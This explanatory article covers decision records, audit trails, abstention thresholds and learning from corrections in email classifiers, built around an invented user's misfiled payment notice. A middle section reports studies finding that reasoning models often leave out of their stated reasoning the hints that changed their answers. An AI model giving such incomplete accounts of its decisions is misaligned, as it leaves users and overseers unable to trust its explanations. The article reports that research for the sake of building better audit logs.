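# Audit trails and learning from user corrections in automated email classifiers

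## How an email classifier files a message and learns from its user

An email classifier is a program that labels incoming messages, for example as spam, promotions or payments. The mail system then files, archives or flags each message, or leaves it in the inbox. Spam filters are the most familiar kind of classifier. Many classifiers also learn from their users. When a user drags a message out of its assigned folder, these classifiers treat similar messages differently afterwards.

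Email classifiers learn from their users because people would file the same message differently. The guide to POPFile, a free mail sorter from 2002, gives the example of a doctor, whose important mail may be full of words that would suggest spam in anyone else's. Wiggins, in *triage embedding classifier*, quotes much the same point made in 2010 by the developers of Gmail's Priority Inbox, which ranks mail by importance.

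Most people do little sorting by hand, though. Grbovic, Halawi and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?*, cite a finding that 70% of users never create a folder, and they found that only 10% of Yahoo mail users moved more than ten messages into folders in six months. Such mailboxes give a classifier that depends on one user's corrections little to learn from. The paper instead proposes one set of categories for everybody. Six of these (one for mail from people, plus career, shopping, travel, finance and social for mail from machines) covered about 70% of the traffic. Gmail's tabs for promotions, social mail and updates follow the same idea.

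### From arrival to action

Maya, an invented user, runs a design studio and invoices her clients through a billing platform. From the same address, the platform sends her promotions for its paid plans and notices that a client has paid or a payment has failed. When a failed-payment notice arrives, it goes through a typical series of steps, though real systems skip some or change the order.

The classifier first collects the information it will use to label the message, usually the sender, subject, date and part of the body. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) describes a personal inbox agent called Foyer, whose models receive only the first 1,500 characters of the body, so later text cannot affect the label.

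The classifier next checks its fixed rules. In POPFile, these rules are called "magnets". They send every message from a chosen sender to a chosen category, bypassing the trained filter. A magnet can match one address or a whole domain, with or without its subdomains. That choice sets its *scope*, the future messages to which a preference applies. Maya has no rule for the billing platform, so the notice moves on to the next step.

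The classifier then looks up the sender in her contacts. Foyer stores each sender's relationship to the owner (client, supplier, family and so on) with the contact and applies it to every message from that address. For Maya's notice, the lookup returns "supplier", which is correct but doesn't help much because the promotions come from the same supplier.

A model does the remaining work by examining the text and returning a label, perhaps with a probability. Here it returns "payments", and the mail system leaves the notice at the top of her inbox. If no label had been clearly more likely than the others, the model could have abstained. An *abstention* is a decision not to file a message, but to leave it in the inbox or ask the user.

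The *source* of a decision is the component or person that made it: a user rule, the contact lookup, a trained model, a language model, a fallback for when the model fails, or the user. The mix of sources varies between systems. In the six days after Lucca rebuilt Foyer in October 2026, rules classified 27 of 129 messages and a language model classified the other 102.

As it handles each message, the classifier writes an entry called a *decision record*. An *audit trail* links these records to the user's corrections and to the history of changes in what the classifier has learned, so that someone can later reconstruct why the classifier filed a message where it did.

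### A label does nothing by itself

Early filters labeled messages and left a separate program to act on the label. POPFile's *What is the X-Text-Classification header?* explains that the filter can write the category it assigns into an extra header line on the message. The user then sets up a rule in the mail client that moves messages with that header into a folder. SpamBayes, another free filter from 2002, works the same way. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) explains that it can add a header that reads spam, ham (wanted mail) or unsure, and a separate filter acts on that header.

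It helps to distinguish labelling a message from acting on the label, even when one product does both, because a wrong label does harm only through what happens next. Suppose the model had labelled Maya's failed-payment notice "promotions". She would still read the notice if the label only added a coloured tag, but she would miss a payment if the mail system archived promotions.

The code that turns a model's labels into an action can matter as much as the model. Foyer's model labels a message by whether it needs a reply, whether it needs action within 48 hours, and whether it is noise. If the labels conflict, the program follows a policy that can be changed without changing the model. Under one policy, "noise" overrides the other labels, so the program ignores a message marked as both noise and needing a reply. Under another, the reply label overrides "noise", and under a third, the program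 shows the conflict to the owner.

The consequences of a label can also grow after the classifier is in use. Google gave Gmail's AI Inbox, which turns mail into a list of to-dos and topics, to testers in January 2026 and opened it to cheaper subscriptions in May. It was still in beta that June, when Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) reported that it draws only on the Primary tab, so it never includes messages filed under Promotions. A payment notice misfiled there still sits in a tab that Maya might glance at, but it is now also missing from the list she relies on. The reviewer found the feature inconsistent, since he and his partner sometimes got the same email and only one of them saw it highlighted. He also wanted a way to choose senders it should always show.

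Mail agents go further, since they decide which messages their owner hears about. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes getting a morning summary of his inbox from each of Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet. He rejects the replies they draft, but rates them highly at choosing which messages he needs to see. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he is content to rely on their choices. This is one user's impression, and a user who has stopped checking cannot easily notice what an agent left out.

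### Kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier is a list of keywords. It labels a message "payments" if "invoice" appears in the subject, and "other" if no keyword does. Anyone can see why a message got its label, but the list would also label a promotion "payments" if its subject offered "your first invoice free".

Naive Bayes replaces the list with counts from the user's own mail. POPFile represents each category, which it calls a bucket, by the words in it and their frequencies. For a message *E* with words *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, the probability of bucket *B* is proportional to

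P(*B*) × P(*w*₁ | *B*) × … × P(*w*ₘ | *B*)

where P(*B*) is how common the bucket is and P(*w* | *B*) is how common the word is within it. The method is "naive" because it multiplies the words' probabilities as if each word occurred independently of the others. Suppose "declined" makes up one word in 1,000 of Maya's payment notices and one in 100,000 of her promotions. That single word multiplies the odds in favour of "payments" by 100. By default POPFile leaves a message unclassified unless one bucket is 100 times more certain than another, so if the rest of the message is evenly balanced, this one word is just enough. The user can change the margin, which POPFile's *What is unclassified?* describes as the point at which the two highest scores count as equal.

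Multiplying many word probabilities tends to push the result to an extreme. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that the project's first scoring scheme put nearly every message close to 0 or 1, including a significant number it misclassified. The developers eventually switched to computing separate scores for spam and ham. The result is "unsure" if both scores are low, because the message resembles nothing in the training mail, or if both are high, because it resembles both kinds. Commercial mail from a company the user deals with, such as the mail Maya's billing platform sends, is often marked "unsure" the first time because it shares its language with spam, but a little training corrects this.

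Logistic regression also learns from one user's labelled messages, but it fits a weight to each feature of a message. It adds up the weights of the features present and converts the total *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The features can be words, but Wiggins used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. He trained his classifier on a few hundred of his own recent emails.

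A language model needs no training on the user's mail. It receives the message with some instructions and generates a label as text. The instructions can include a *preference memory*, a text store of the user's preferences that the model reads before it decides. Products of this kind accept requests in ordinary language. For example, Inbox Zero, a mail assistant, advertises rules in plain English along with automatic labelling and archiving. Generating text is slow because every token (a word or piece of a word) takes another pass through the network. *GLiDE* (2026) points out that a program then has to parse the answer and still has no direct probability for each option.

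Multiplying the probabilities of a label's tokens gives the probability of the label. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes two problems with this method. The probabilities of all the permitted labels may add up to less than one, because the model also gives some probability to text that isn't a label. And neither of the usual stages of training, predicting the next token and tuning to human preferences, requires a label's probability to match how often the label is right. This match is called *calibration*. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct (*Narrow Decision Models*, 2026).

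Typed decision models, a product category that dates from September 2026, take a message, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option instead of text. *GLiDE* gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged, for which the desired output is refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11 and ask for more information 0.04. The paper's method gives each option a one-letter code and ends the prompt just before the answer, so that a single pass through the model yields a probability for every letter.

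The first such model on the market was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released on 15 September. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost. The typed format showed no accuracy advantage over reading label probabilities from a comparable language model, and Tang and Zheng warn that nine days of work on one hosted product is early evidence. The probabilities cover only the options the caller supplies, so when an email fits none of them, the probability is still divided among them unless the caller adds a "none of these" option.

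### How a correction changes later decisions

A *correction* is a user action that contradicts a decision, such as moving a message or changing its label. The classifier uses corrections, and sometimes other behaviour, to derive a *learned preference*, which is a rule, a weight, a threshold, a stored example or a written note that affects later decisions. It applies the new preference to the next similar message, and the user again corrects the decision or lets it stand.

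Bogofilter's *GETTING STARTED* describes a simple way for a command-line spam filter to learn from its user. The user registers a message as spam with one option or as non-spam with another, and Bogofilter adds the message's words to that user's word list. It then scores later mail against the updated list.

Filters of that generation differed in which user actions they treated as corrections. POPFile learns only when the user reclassifies a message in its own interface. According to its documentation, it "will not learn behind your back", so moving a message between folders in the mail client does not retrain it. POPFile's experimental module for IMAP, the protocol for mail that stays on a server, does learn from such moves. When the user moves a message from one of the module's folders to another, the module retrains the filter, using the new folder as the correct classification. This saves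 the user a step, but the user can no longer move a message between those folders without retraining the filter.

POPFile learns nothing from a message that the user leaves alone. By contrast, Linux Journal's *An Introduction to the Spambayes Project* describes a SpamBayes set-up that trains every morning on all the new messages in the mail folders, including any that the user has refiled. Leaving a message where it is therefore counts as agreement. This gives the filter far more to learn from, which is useful when few people correct anything, but a mistake that nobody notices by morning also becomes a training example.

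SpamBayes recommended training on recent mail because what a user wants changes over time. *Drift* is a growing gap between what the classifier does and what the user wants, whichever of the two has changed. A rising *override rate*, the share of a preference's decisions that the user reverses, may be a sign of drift. Another way to look for drift is *replay*, which means running stored messages through a changed classifier to see which decisions differ.

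Over two weeks, the billing platform sends Maya three promotions for its annual plan. Her classifier leaves each one in her inbox, and she archives it. The classifier learns from her behaviour, so it counts the three archivings as corrections. To learn from them, it has to determine which other messages they apply to, and the three promotions share the word "upgrade", the layout, the "promotions" label and the sender.

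The sender is the easiest feature to match, and often a reasonable choice. Grbovic and colleagues list companies whose domain covers several kinds of mail, such as a resort operator with separate addresses for its shop, bookings, job offers and payroll. A rule for a single address would keep these apart, while a rule for the whole domain would mix them up. Maya's billing platform, however, has only one address, so the classifier begins to archive everything the platform sends.

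## Record what was decided, by what, and on what evidence

On 14 September 2026, the billing platform notifies Maya that a client's card payment has failed. Her classifier archives the notice, as it now does with everything from that address. Two weeks later she notices that the invoice is still unpaid, searches for the client's name and finds the notice in her archive. She wants to know why the classifier archived it and whether it did the same with other messages. Rerunning the classifier may not show why, because it has kept learning and could now treat the notice differently, so she has to consult the decision record.

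The table shows a full record of that decision. In Maya's system, the model labels every message, and a learned preference can then override the label's usual action.

| Field | Entry for Maya's notice | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision 8214, message 7731, thread 5520 | Which message was it, and which later corrections belong to it? |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:14:07 | Did the decision come before or after a given change? |
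| Input | Sender, subject, date and first 1,500 characters of the body, exactly as they went to the model; hash 9f2c… | What information did the model have? |
| Label | Payments, 0.91 | Did the model identify the message correctly? |
| Runners-up | Promotions 0.06, other 0.03 | How close was the choice? |
| Action | Archive | What happened to the message? |
| Source | User rule | Which component needs fixing? |
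| Evidence | Rule 14, "archive mail from this sender", which the classifier derived on 11 September from decisions 7702, 7951 and 8160 | Why did that component act as it did? |
| Versions | Model 3, prompt 12, thresholds 4, preference set 41 | Can anyone repeat the decision? |

The model labelled the notice correctly and with high confidence, but a rule caused the wrong action. In a log that kept only labels, this message would look like a success.

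The classifier derived rule 14 from Maya's behaviour, so the record lists the three earlier decisions behind the rule as well as its text. Anyone who looks up those decisions will find that all three messages were promotions and that the rule covers far more than promotions.

Recording the runner-up labels and their scores helps separate clear cases from close ones. If the model gives "payments" 0.48 and "promotions" 0.47, a small change to the prompt might reverse the label. A classifier should also write a record when it abstains, with a code for the reason.

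### The message and the text the model received

The message identifier connects the decision to whatever Maya does with the message later. An email's Message-ID header isn't always reliable for this. The documentation of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, mentions mailing-list software that moves the original Message-ID to another header and substitutes its own. The record should therefore also hold the mail system's own identifier for the message.

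The input is harder to record accurately, because a classifier rarely examines the message as Maya sees it. SpamAssassin prepares several versions of each message. A "body" test gets plain text with the subject line added at the top, while a "rawbody" test gets text that still contains HTML tags. For body tests, the filter also splits any line longer than 2 kB, which can stop a pattern from matching, according to the documentation. Someone reading the original message would see the phrase the pattern was meant to match and not know why the test missed it.

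Truncation causes similar confusion. Maya's system, like Foyer, cuts the body off after 1,500 characters, so if the billing platform puts a long banner about its annual plan above the payment notice, the model may receive only the banner. A language model's input also includes the instructions and any entries from the preference memory, so the record should list which entries went into the prompt.

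Storing all this text means keeping a second copy of Maya's mail, which raises questions of privacy and retention. A developer could instead store a hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. To check what the model received, the developer can prepare the message from the mailbox in the same way and compare its hash with the stored one. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so this check is impossible once Maya has deleted the message.

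Some evidence comes from outside the mailbox, and nobody can regenerate it later. For example, SpamAssassin checks the machines that relayed a message against blocklists on other servers, and the results may be different tomorrow. By default it waits up to 15 seconds for replies, and less once most have arrived. A lookup that times out adds nothing to the score, and neither does one that finds no match, so the record needs separate entries for "no match" and "no answer".

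### What a missing field hides

If Maya's record left out the source and its evidence, a developer would see the label "payments" at 0.91 and the action "archive", but couldn't tell whether a rule archived the notice, the code that turns labels into actions had a bug, or Maya archived it herself and forgot. The developer might then retrain the model or reword its prompt, even though the model had labeled the notice correctly.

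A missing preference version can also hide a fault if the rule has since changed. Suppose Maya moved another of the platform's messages back to her inbox a few days before she found the notice, and the classifier responded by narrowing rule 14 to promotions. The developer looks up rule 14, finds that it doesn't match the notice, reruns the classifier on the notice and sees it stay in the inbox, so the fault seems never to have existed.

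The version number also helps the developer find the other messages that the old rule caught, which are otherwise mixed up with promotions that the narrower rule archived correctly. The developer can search for every record in which rule 14 set the action under the older preference sets, and restore those messages. This works only if the system keeps its old preference sets instead of overwriting them with each change.

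### Two early designs

SpamAssassin writes its record into the message itself. It runs many small tests, each worth some number of points, and by default tags a message as spam if the total reaches 5.0. SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean ?* gives an example of the resulting header, shown here without most of its tests:

`X-Spam-Status: Yes, score=21.6 required=4.0 tests=BATMAIL,BAYES_99,… autolearn=spam version=3.2.1`

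This message scored 21.6 against a threshold of 4.0, which someone had evidently lowered from the default. Fifteen tests fired, including several blocklist lookups and BAYES_99, which comes from a trained word filter. The remaining fields show that the filter used the message as a training example of spam and give the software version. Wanted mail gets the same header with "No" at the front, so a user can also investigate messages that the filter let through.

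SpamAssassin's default header omits some details an auditor would want, though an administrator can add many of them. It lists the names of the tests but not their points. It gives the version of the software but not of the rules, which are versioned separately. It also omits helper tests, even when a combined test that fired depends on them.

Another optional header lists the words that the trained filter rated most typical of spam. In one example from the documentation, `0.989-6--0h-4s--4d--remove.php`, the token "remove.php" has a spam probability of 0.989. It had appeared in no wanted messages (0h, for ham) and four spam messages (4s), most recently four days earlier (4d). The 6 is the "declassification distance", meaning that the filter would have stopped treating the token as a sign of spam if it had appeared in six more wanted messages.

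The autolearn field is harder to interpret. SpamAssassin automatically trains its word filter on messages with very high or very low scores. It chooses them using a separate score that ignores the word filter's own tests and any tests that depend on user configuration. According to its documentation, this score is likely to differ from the one in the header. A reader may therefore see a high score next to "autolearn=no" and be unable to tell why, unless the administrator has added the training score to the header. Learning from a message is a separate decision, so the record should include the evidence for it.

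Senders can write headers too, which is a weakness of keeping the record in the message. SpamAssassin therefore removes every header that begins with "X-Spam-" before adding its own. A header that the filter writes at delivery also can't show what the user did afterwards.

*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, describes a database with one record for each combination of user and message. When a message arrived, the system calculated its features, from a set of several hundred, and saved them in the record. Some described the sender, such as the share of the sender's mail that the recipient read. Others described the thread, such as whether the recipient had started it, which is one reason to store a thread identifier. The system later added the user's actions, such as opening the message or replying. If it had appended everything to a file instead,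 sorting the entries by user would have taken hundreds of machines several hours.

Saving the features at ranking time also keeps the user's later actions out of them. If Maya ignores a message, the share of that sender's mail that she reads goes down, so a share calculated afterwards would already include her reaction to the message.

The record must also show whether the user had a chance to react. Priority Inbox did not learn from messages the user had no chance to see, and it ignored actions taken after a cutoff measured in days.

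Each feature in Priority Inbox had a weight *g* that all users shared and a weight *w* for the individual user. The score of a message with features *f* was

*s* = Σ *f*ᵢ*g*ᵢ + Σ *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Because the score is a sum, a developer can see how much of it came from the shared weights and how much from the user's own. Each user also had their own threshold for calling a message important, which moved immediately when they marked several messages as important or several as unimportant. The same message with the same score could therefore be classified as important one day and unimportant the next.

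Aberdeen and colleagues tested personal weights and thresholds on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. Personal weights reduced the error rate from 45% to 38%, and personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. People mostly mark messages that the system got wrong, so these rates are much higher than those for ordinary mail. Still, a threshold that affects the results this much belongs in the record.

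Google built these records for training and deleted the features afterwards. Users got a short explanation instead. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) announced that hovering over the importance marker would show one, such as "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation." "Mainly" is accurate because the score adds up many features.

### A current log of model calls

The automation company UiPath documents a newer kind of audit log for Communications Mining, its product that uses language models to label business messages and extract data from them. The log records each of these operations. When a model labels a sample of messages, the log holds the sample and the labels. When a model extracts data from a message, the log holds the raw response but identifies the request by the message's ID. Administrators can view entries for 60 days and export them to keep them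 longer. They can also mask personal information before it reaches the model, or turn off saving of inputs and outputs.

This log preserves what the model returned, whereas SpamAssassin's header lists the tests behind a score and Priority Inbox's records include what the user did next. A log of model calls omits what happens after the call, so in Maya's system it would contain "payments, 0.91" but nothing about rule 14.

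One UiPath feature suggests labels for groups of similar messages, and the log also stores the reasoning behind those suggestions. This reasoning is easy to read and looks like the explanation an auditor wants.

### How far to trust a written explanation

The program archived Maya's notice because its sender matched Rule 14. A feature weight also contributes to a decision, because the score includes it. A language model's explanation is a further output, and if the model writes it after the label, it can't have influenced the label. Reasoning models write out their reasoning first, so that text can affect the label, but it may still leave out other things that did.

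Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' reasoning mentions hints that changed their answers. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to a particular answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete.

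Both of those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints all pointed to a wrong answer, and included a professor's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a claim that the model had chosen this answer before. Over 41,832 runs, the hints that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had no clear relation to model size.

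For a mail classifier, the most relevant hint is the claim that the model chose this answer before. A preference memory contains similar statements, such as that Maya archives mail from a certain sender. This hint had the lowest rate, at 35.5%. The figure comes from exam questions and may not carry over to email. Still, it is a good reason to have the program log which memory entries were in the prompt rather than rely on the model to mention them.

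The percentages also depend heavily on how they are counted. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge of whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. A second method combined keyword search with a panel of three other models and gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same cases. For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Young did not check either method against labels made by hand. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the main judge, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model in between.

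Reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and the answer that the user sees, and a product might log only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used none of the keywords in 819 answers. Keyword search is crude, since a word like "consistent" can appear in long reasoning without referring to the hint. But the gap between the reasoning and the answers is large enough that a system should log the reasoning whenever the provider makes it available.

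There is also evidence in favour of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, both with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

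(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, for instance, they would have gained 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an observer lacks. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

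These results are compatible with Young's. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations are informative on average, but the explanation for the one message Maya is asking about may leave out the cause. The record can store the model's explanation, as long as it goes in a separate field for generated text and doesn't replace the source or the evidence.

Asking a model for two kinds of explanation and comparing them can catch some bad ones. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested this on models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It compared the features each model rated most important with the changes the model predicted would reverse its answer. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 the two had little in common, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. If an email classifier rates the subject line as decisive but predicts that changing the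 sender would reverse its answer, at least one of its explanations is doubtful.

### Remove the alleged cause and rerun

A stated reason implies that the result would have been different without that cause. A developer can test this by rerunning the classifier on the stored input, with the same versions and only that cause removed. The test is simple for rule 14, because the notice stays in Maya's inbox every time the classifier runs with the rule switched off.

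Suppose instead that Maya's system used a language model for the whole decision, and that its preference memory included the line "Maya archives mail from the billing platform". The model archives the notice and explains that it is a routine account message. The developer first rewrites the phrases that make the notice look routine, and the model still archives it. The developer then restores the text and deletes the memory line. This time the notice stays in the inbox, so the decision depended on the memory line, which the model had left out of its explanation.

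Each rerun should start in a new conversation, because the original answer can bias the new one if it is still in the context (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025).

The edited message should also remain a plausible email. A blank subject line might itself look suspicious, so a neutral one is a better substitute. Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that insert random words, because the resulting text no longer resembles real data. They also object to changing only one thing at a time, since models often respond to combinations.

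Testing causes one at a time can miss a cause that acts in combination with others. In SpamAssassin's example, the message exceeded the threshold by 17.6 points. All 15 tests contributed to the score, but probably none was worth more than that, so removing any one of them would still have left the message marked as spam. If deleting the memory line changes nothing, the developer should also try deleting it along with other likely causes before ruling it out.

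The model can suggest what to remove. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) studies whether a model can pick out the few words that led to its label, partly to provide auditable records. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that the label would flip, and then classify the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

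In one variant, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to name the key evidence before it edited the text. The edits then matched the passages people had marked as important more closely but flipped the label less often, so the explanations looked better to a person but described the model's behaviour less well. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and chose between only two labels, so the exact rates may not apply to a current mail classifier. Rerunning the classifier on each edit the model proposes is still sensible.

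### Repeat the run when the model is not deterministic

A language model can give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses between them. Suppose "payments" has a probability of 0.6 and "promotions" 0.4. At temperature 1, the model chooses "payments" 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it does so about 69% of the time, and at temperatures close to 0, almost always. So the record should include the temperature along with the versions.

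A temperature of 0 doesn't make a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, fully repeatable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that the server handles several requests in one batch, and the other requests can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let the user set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. In that study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times. Its overall success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. An email classifier's average accuracy could likewise stay stable while its decision on the message under investigation changed.

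The variation matters most when the model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. At a low temperature, Maya's notice, at 0.91, would probably get the same label nearly every time, but a message at 0.55 might not.

If you rerun the model only once, you can easily mistake chance for a cause. Suppose a model labels a message "promotions" in 30% of runs and "payments" in the other 70%, and the removed text has no effect. One run before the removal and one run after it will still give different labels 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). With ten runs before and ten after, there is less than a 1% chance that the number of "promotions" labels will differ by six or more. Some of the changed answers in *Lie to Me* may also have been chance, because Young compared one run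 without the hint to one run with it, on hosted models.

Running every message in a mailbox twenty times would be expensive, but a developer needs to do this only for disputed decisions. Repeating the runs doesn't help if the provider has replaced the model since the original decision. If the provider offers dated versions, the record should name the one used, and the developer should run the test soon after Maya complains, while that version is still available.

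## Record when the classifier abstains, and why

When the classifier abstains, it can leave the doubtful message in the inbox, where it may be clutter, or prompt the user about it, which interrupts them. Whether to abstain depends on how likely a mistake is and how harmful it would be compared with the clutter or interruption.

### The price of a question

The standard answer, Chow's rule, dates from 1970. If a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*, the classifier should abstain when the probability of its best label is below 1 − *c*, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out for two labels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for a language model that can pass a decision to a person:

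threshold = 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

Suppose Maya loses 10 minutes to each wrong filing and spends 1 minute answering each question. If the classifier's label is right with probability *p*, she loses an average of 10 × (1 − *p*) minutes when it files the message. That is half a minute at *p* = 0.95, so the classifier should file, and two minutes at 0.80, so it should ask. The threshold is 0.90, where filing and asking each take her one minute on average.

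The penalties for abstaining and for errors can also differ between messages. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining depends on the item, so a question could carry a higher penalty while Maya is in a meeting. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, in which the classifier abstains when the expected loss reaches the penalty for abstaining, so some errors can count as worse than others.

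Archiving is a good example of unequal errors. Suppose that archiving a message Maya needs has a penalty of 10, leaving noise in her inbox has a penalty of 1, and leaving a needed message there has none. If the probability of noise is *n*, the average penalty is 10 × (1 − *n*) for archiving and *n* for leaving the message. Archiving has the lower average penalty only when *n* exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. This is slightly above 0.90 because a question always has a penalty of 1, whereas leaving a message has that penalty only if the message is noise.

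With these penalties, asking is never better than leaving the message, because the penalty for leaving it is never more than 1. If the penalty for asking were only 0.5, the classifier should leave messages with a noise probability below 0.5, ask about those between 0.5 and 0.95, and archive the rest.

The model gave Maya's failed-payment notice a 0.91 probability of being "payments", so the probability of noise was at most 0.09. A program that checked the noise probability before archiving would have left the notice in her inbox. Rule 14 bypassed any such check because it archives every email it matches and has no probability to compare with a threshold.

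### Coverage and error

*Coverage* is the share of messages that the classifier files, and the error rate is the share of filed messages that it filed wrongly. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, provide figures for Jev, the typed decision model. Jev judged which of two answers was better, or whether the evidence supported an answer, on 4,850 items with known labels. The researchers used its highest label probability as its confidence. Their results imply this trade-off:

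| Confidence required | Coverage | Error rate on accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.5% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 5.3% |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.2% |

The average error rate can make a lower threshold look better than it is. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 1,412 verdicts, of which about 10% are wrong. If one error is as bad as ten questions, accepting those verdicts has no net benefit, even though the error rate for all accepted verdicts is only 5.3%.

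A log that contains only filed messages can't show coverage, the share of messages the classifier files. The logged error rate would improve if the classifier filed fewer messages, but nobody would see how much more sorting the user had to do. Each abstention therefore needs its own record, with the scores, the threshold in force and whether the classifier asked the user a question.

### Reason codes

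The record should also say why the classifier abstained, because different causes need different repairs.

| Reason code | What happened | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The best label got 0.45, and five others shared the rest | Add a category or examples for this kind of mail |
| Two close labels | "Payments" got 0.48 and "promotions" 0.47 | Define the two labels more clearly, or merge them |
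| Conflicting outputs | The model marked a message as noise and as needing a reply | Decide which output takes priority |
| Unknown sender | The contact lookup found nothing, and the text didn't settle the label | Ask the user who the sender is and store the answer |
| Too little text | The message was a single image, or truncation left only a banner | Read the image, or send more of the body |
| Invalid model output | The model returned a label that doesn't exist | Correct the prompt or the parser |
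| Timeout | The model didn't answer in time | Retry, and check the service |
| Action not permitted | The label was clear, but the user hasn't allowed automatic archiving | Leave the model alone and review the permission |

Several codes can apply to one message, and the record should keep them all. A disagreement between a learned rule and the model could also count as a conflict. Rule 14 required archiving a message that the model had confidently labelled "payments", so a system that checked for such conflicts would have stopped and asked Maya.

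Suppose the classifier abstains on 60 of Maya's 500 messages in a week and logs every one as "other". A developer who wants fewer abstentions lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. If timeouts caused 45 of the 60 abstentions, the lower threshold won't prevent those, and will only make the classifier file some of the doubtful messages it was right to hold back.

If the program assigns a default label whenever the model times out, the failure is harder to notice because the log shows an ordinary decision and coverage appears to be 100%. Different kinds of failed model calls also need separate codes. Across the models that Li and colleagues compared, some calls failed because the answer was malformed, others because of an error at the provider or because the program ran out of retries. Their system for combining two judges passes every invalid answer from the first judge to the second, so a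 formatting fault would show up as extra calls to the more expensive model.

### SpamBayes and PaperRouter-Agent

SpamBayes combines its spam score, *S*, and ham score, *H*, into one score, (1 + *S* − *H*)/2, and by default marks a message "unsure" if the result is between 0.20 and 0.90. Meyer, in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, explains that the range extends further towards spam because losing wanted mail is worse than letting spam through. Typically 1% to 5% of messages are unsure. The user has more messages to correct than with a filter that always decides, but far fewer to look through, because the likely mistakes are in a short list instead of scattered through the spam folder.

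Most of the filter's errors fell in the middle range of scores when Peters (2002), in *spamprob combining*, tested it during development on 20,000 wanted messages and 14,000 spam messages. With a single cutoff at 0.70, the filter made 14 errors. Nine of them were among the 26 messages that scored between 0.50 and 0.80, a range that held less than 0.08% of all messages. No practical unsure range would catch every error, because one wanted message, which quoted a Nigerian scam, scored above 0.9999999.

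An audit trail should store both *S* and *H*, because the combined score doesn't show why the classifier abstained. The combined score is 0.5 whether *S* and *H* are both 0.98 or both 0.03. Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* gives an example of strong evidence on both sides, in which someone forwards a spam message to a friend while discussing spam. When both scores are low, training on the message should help.

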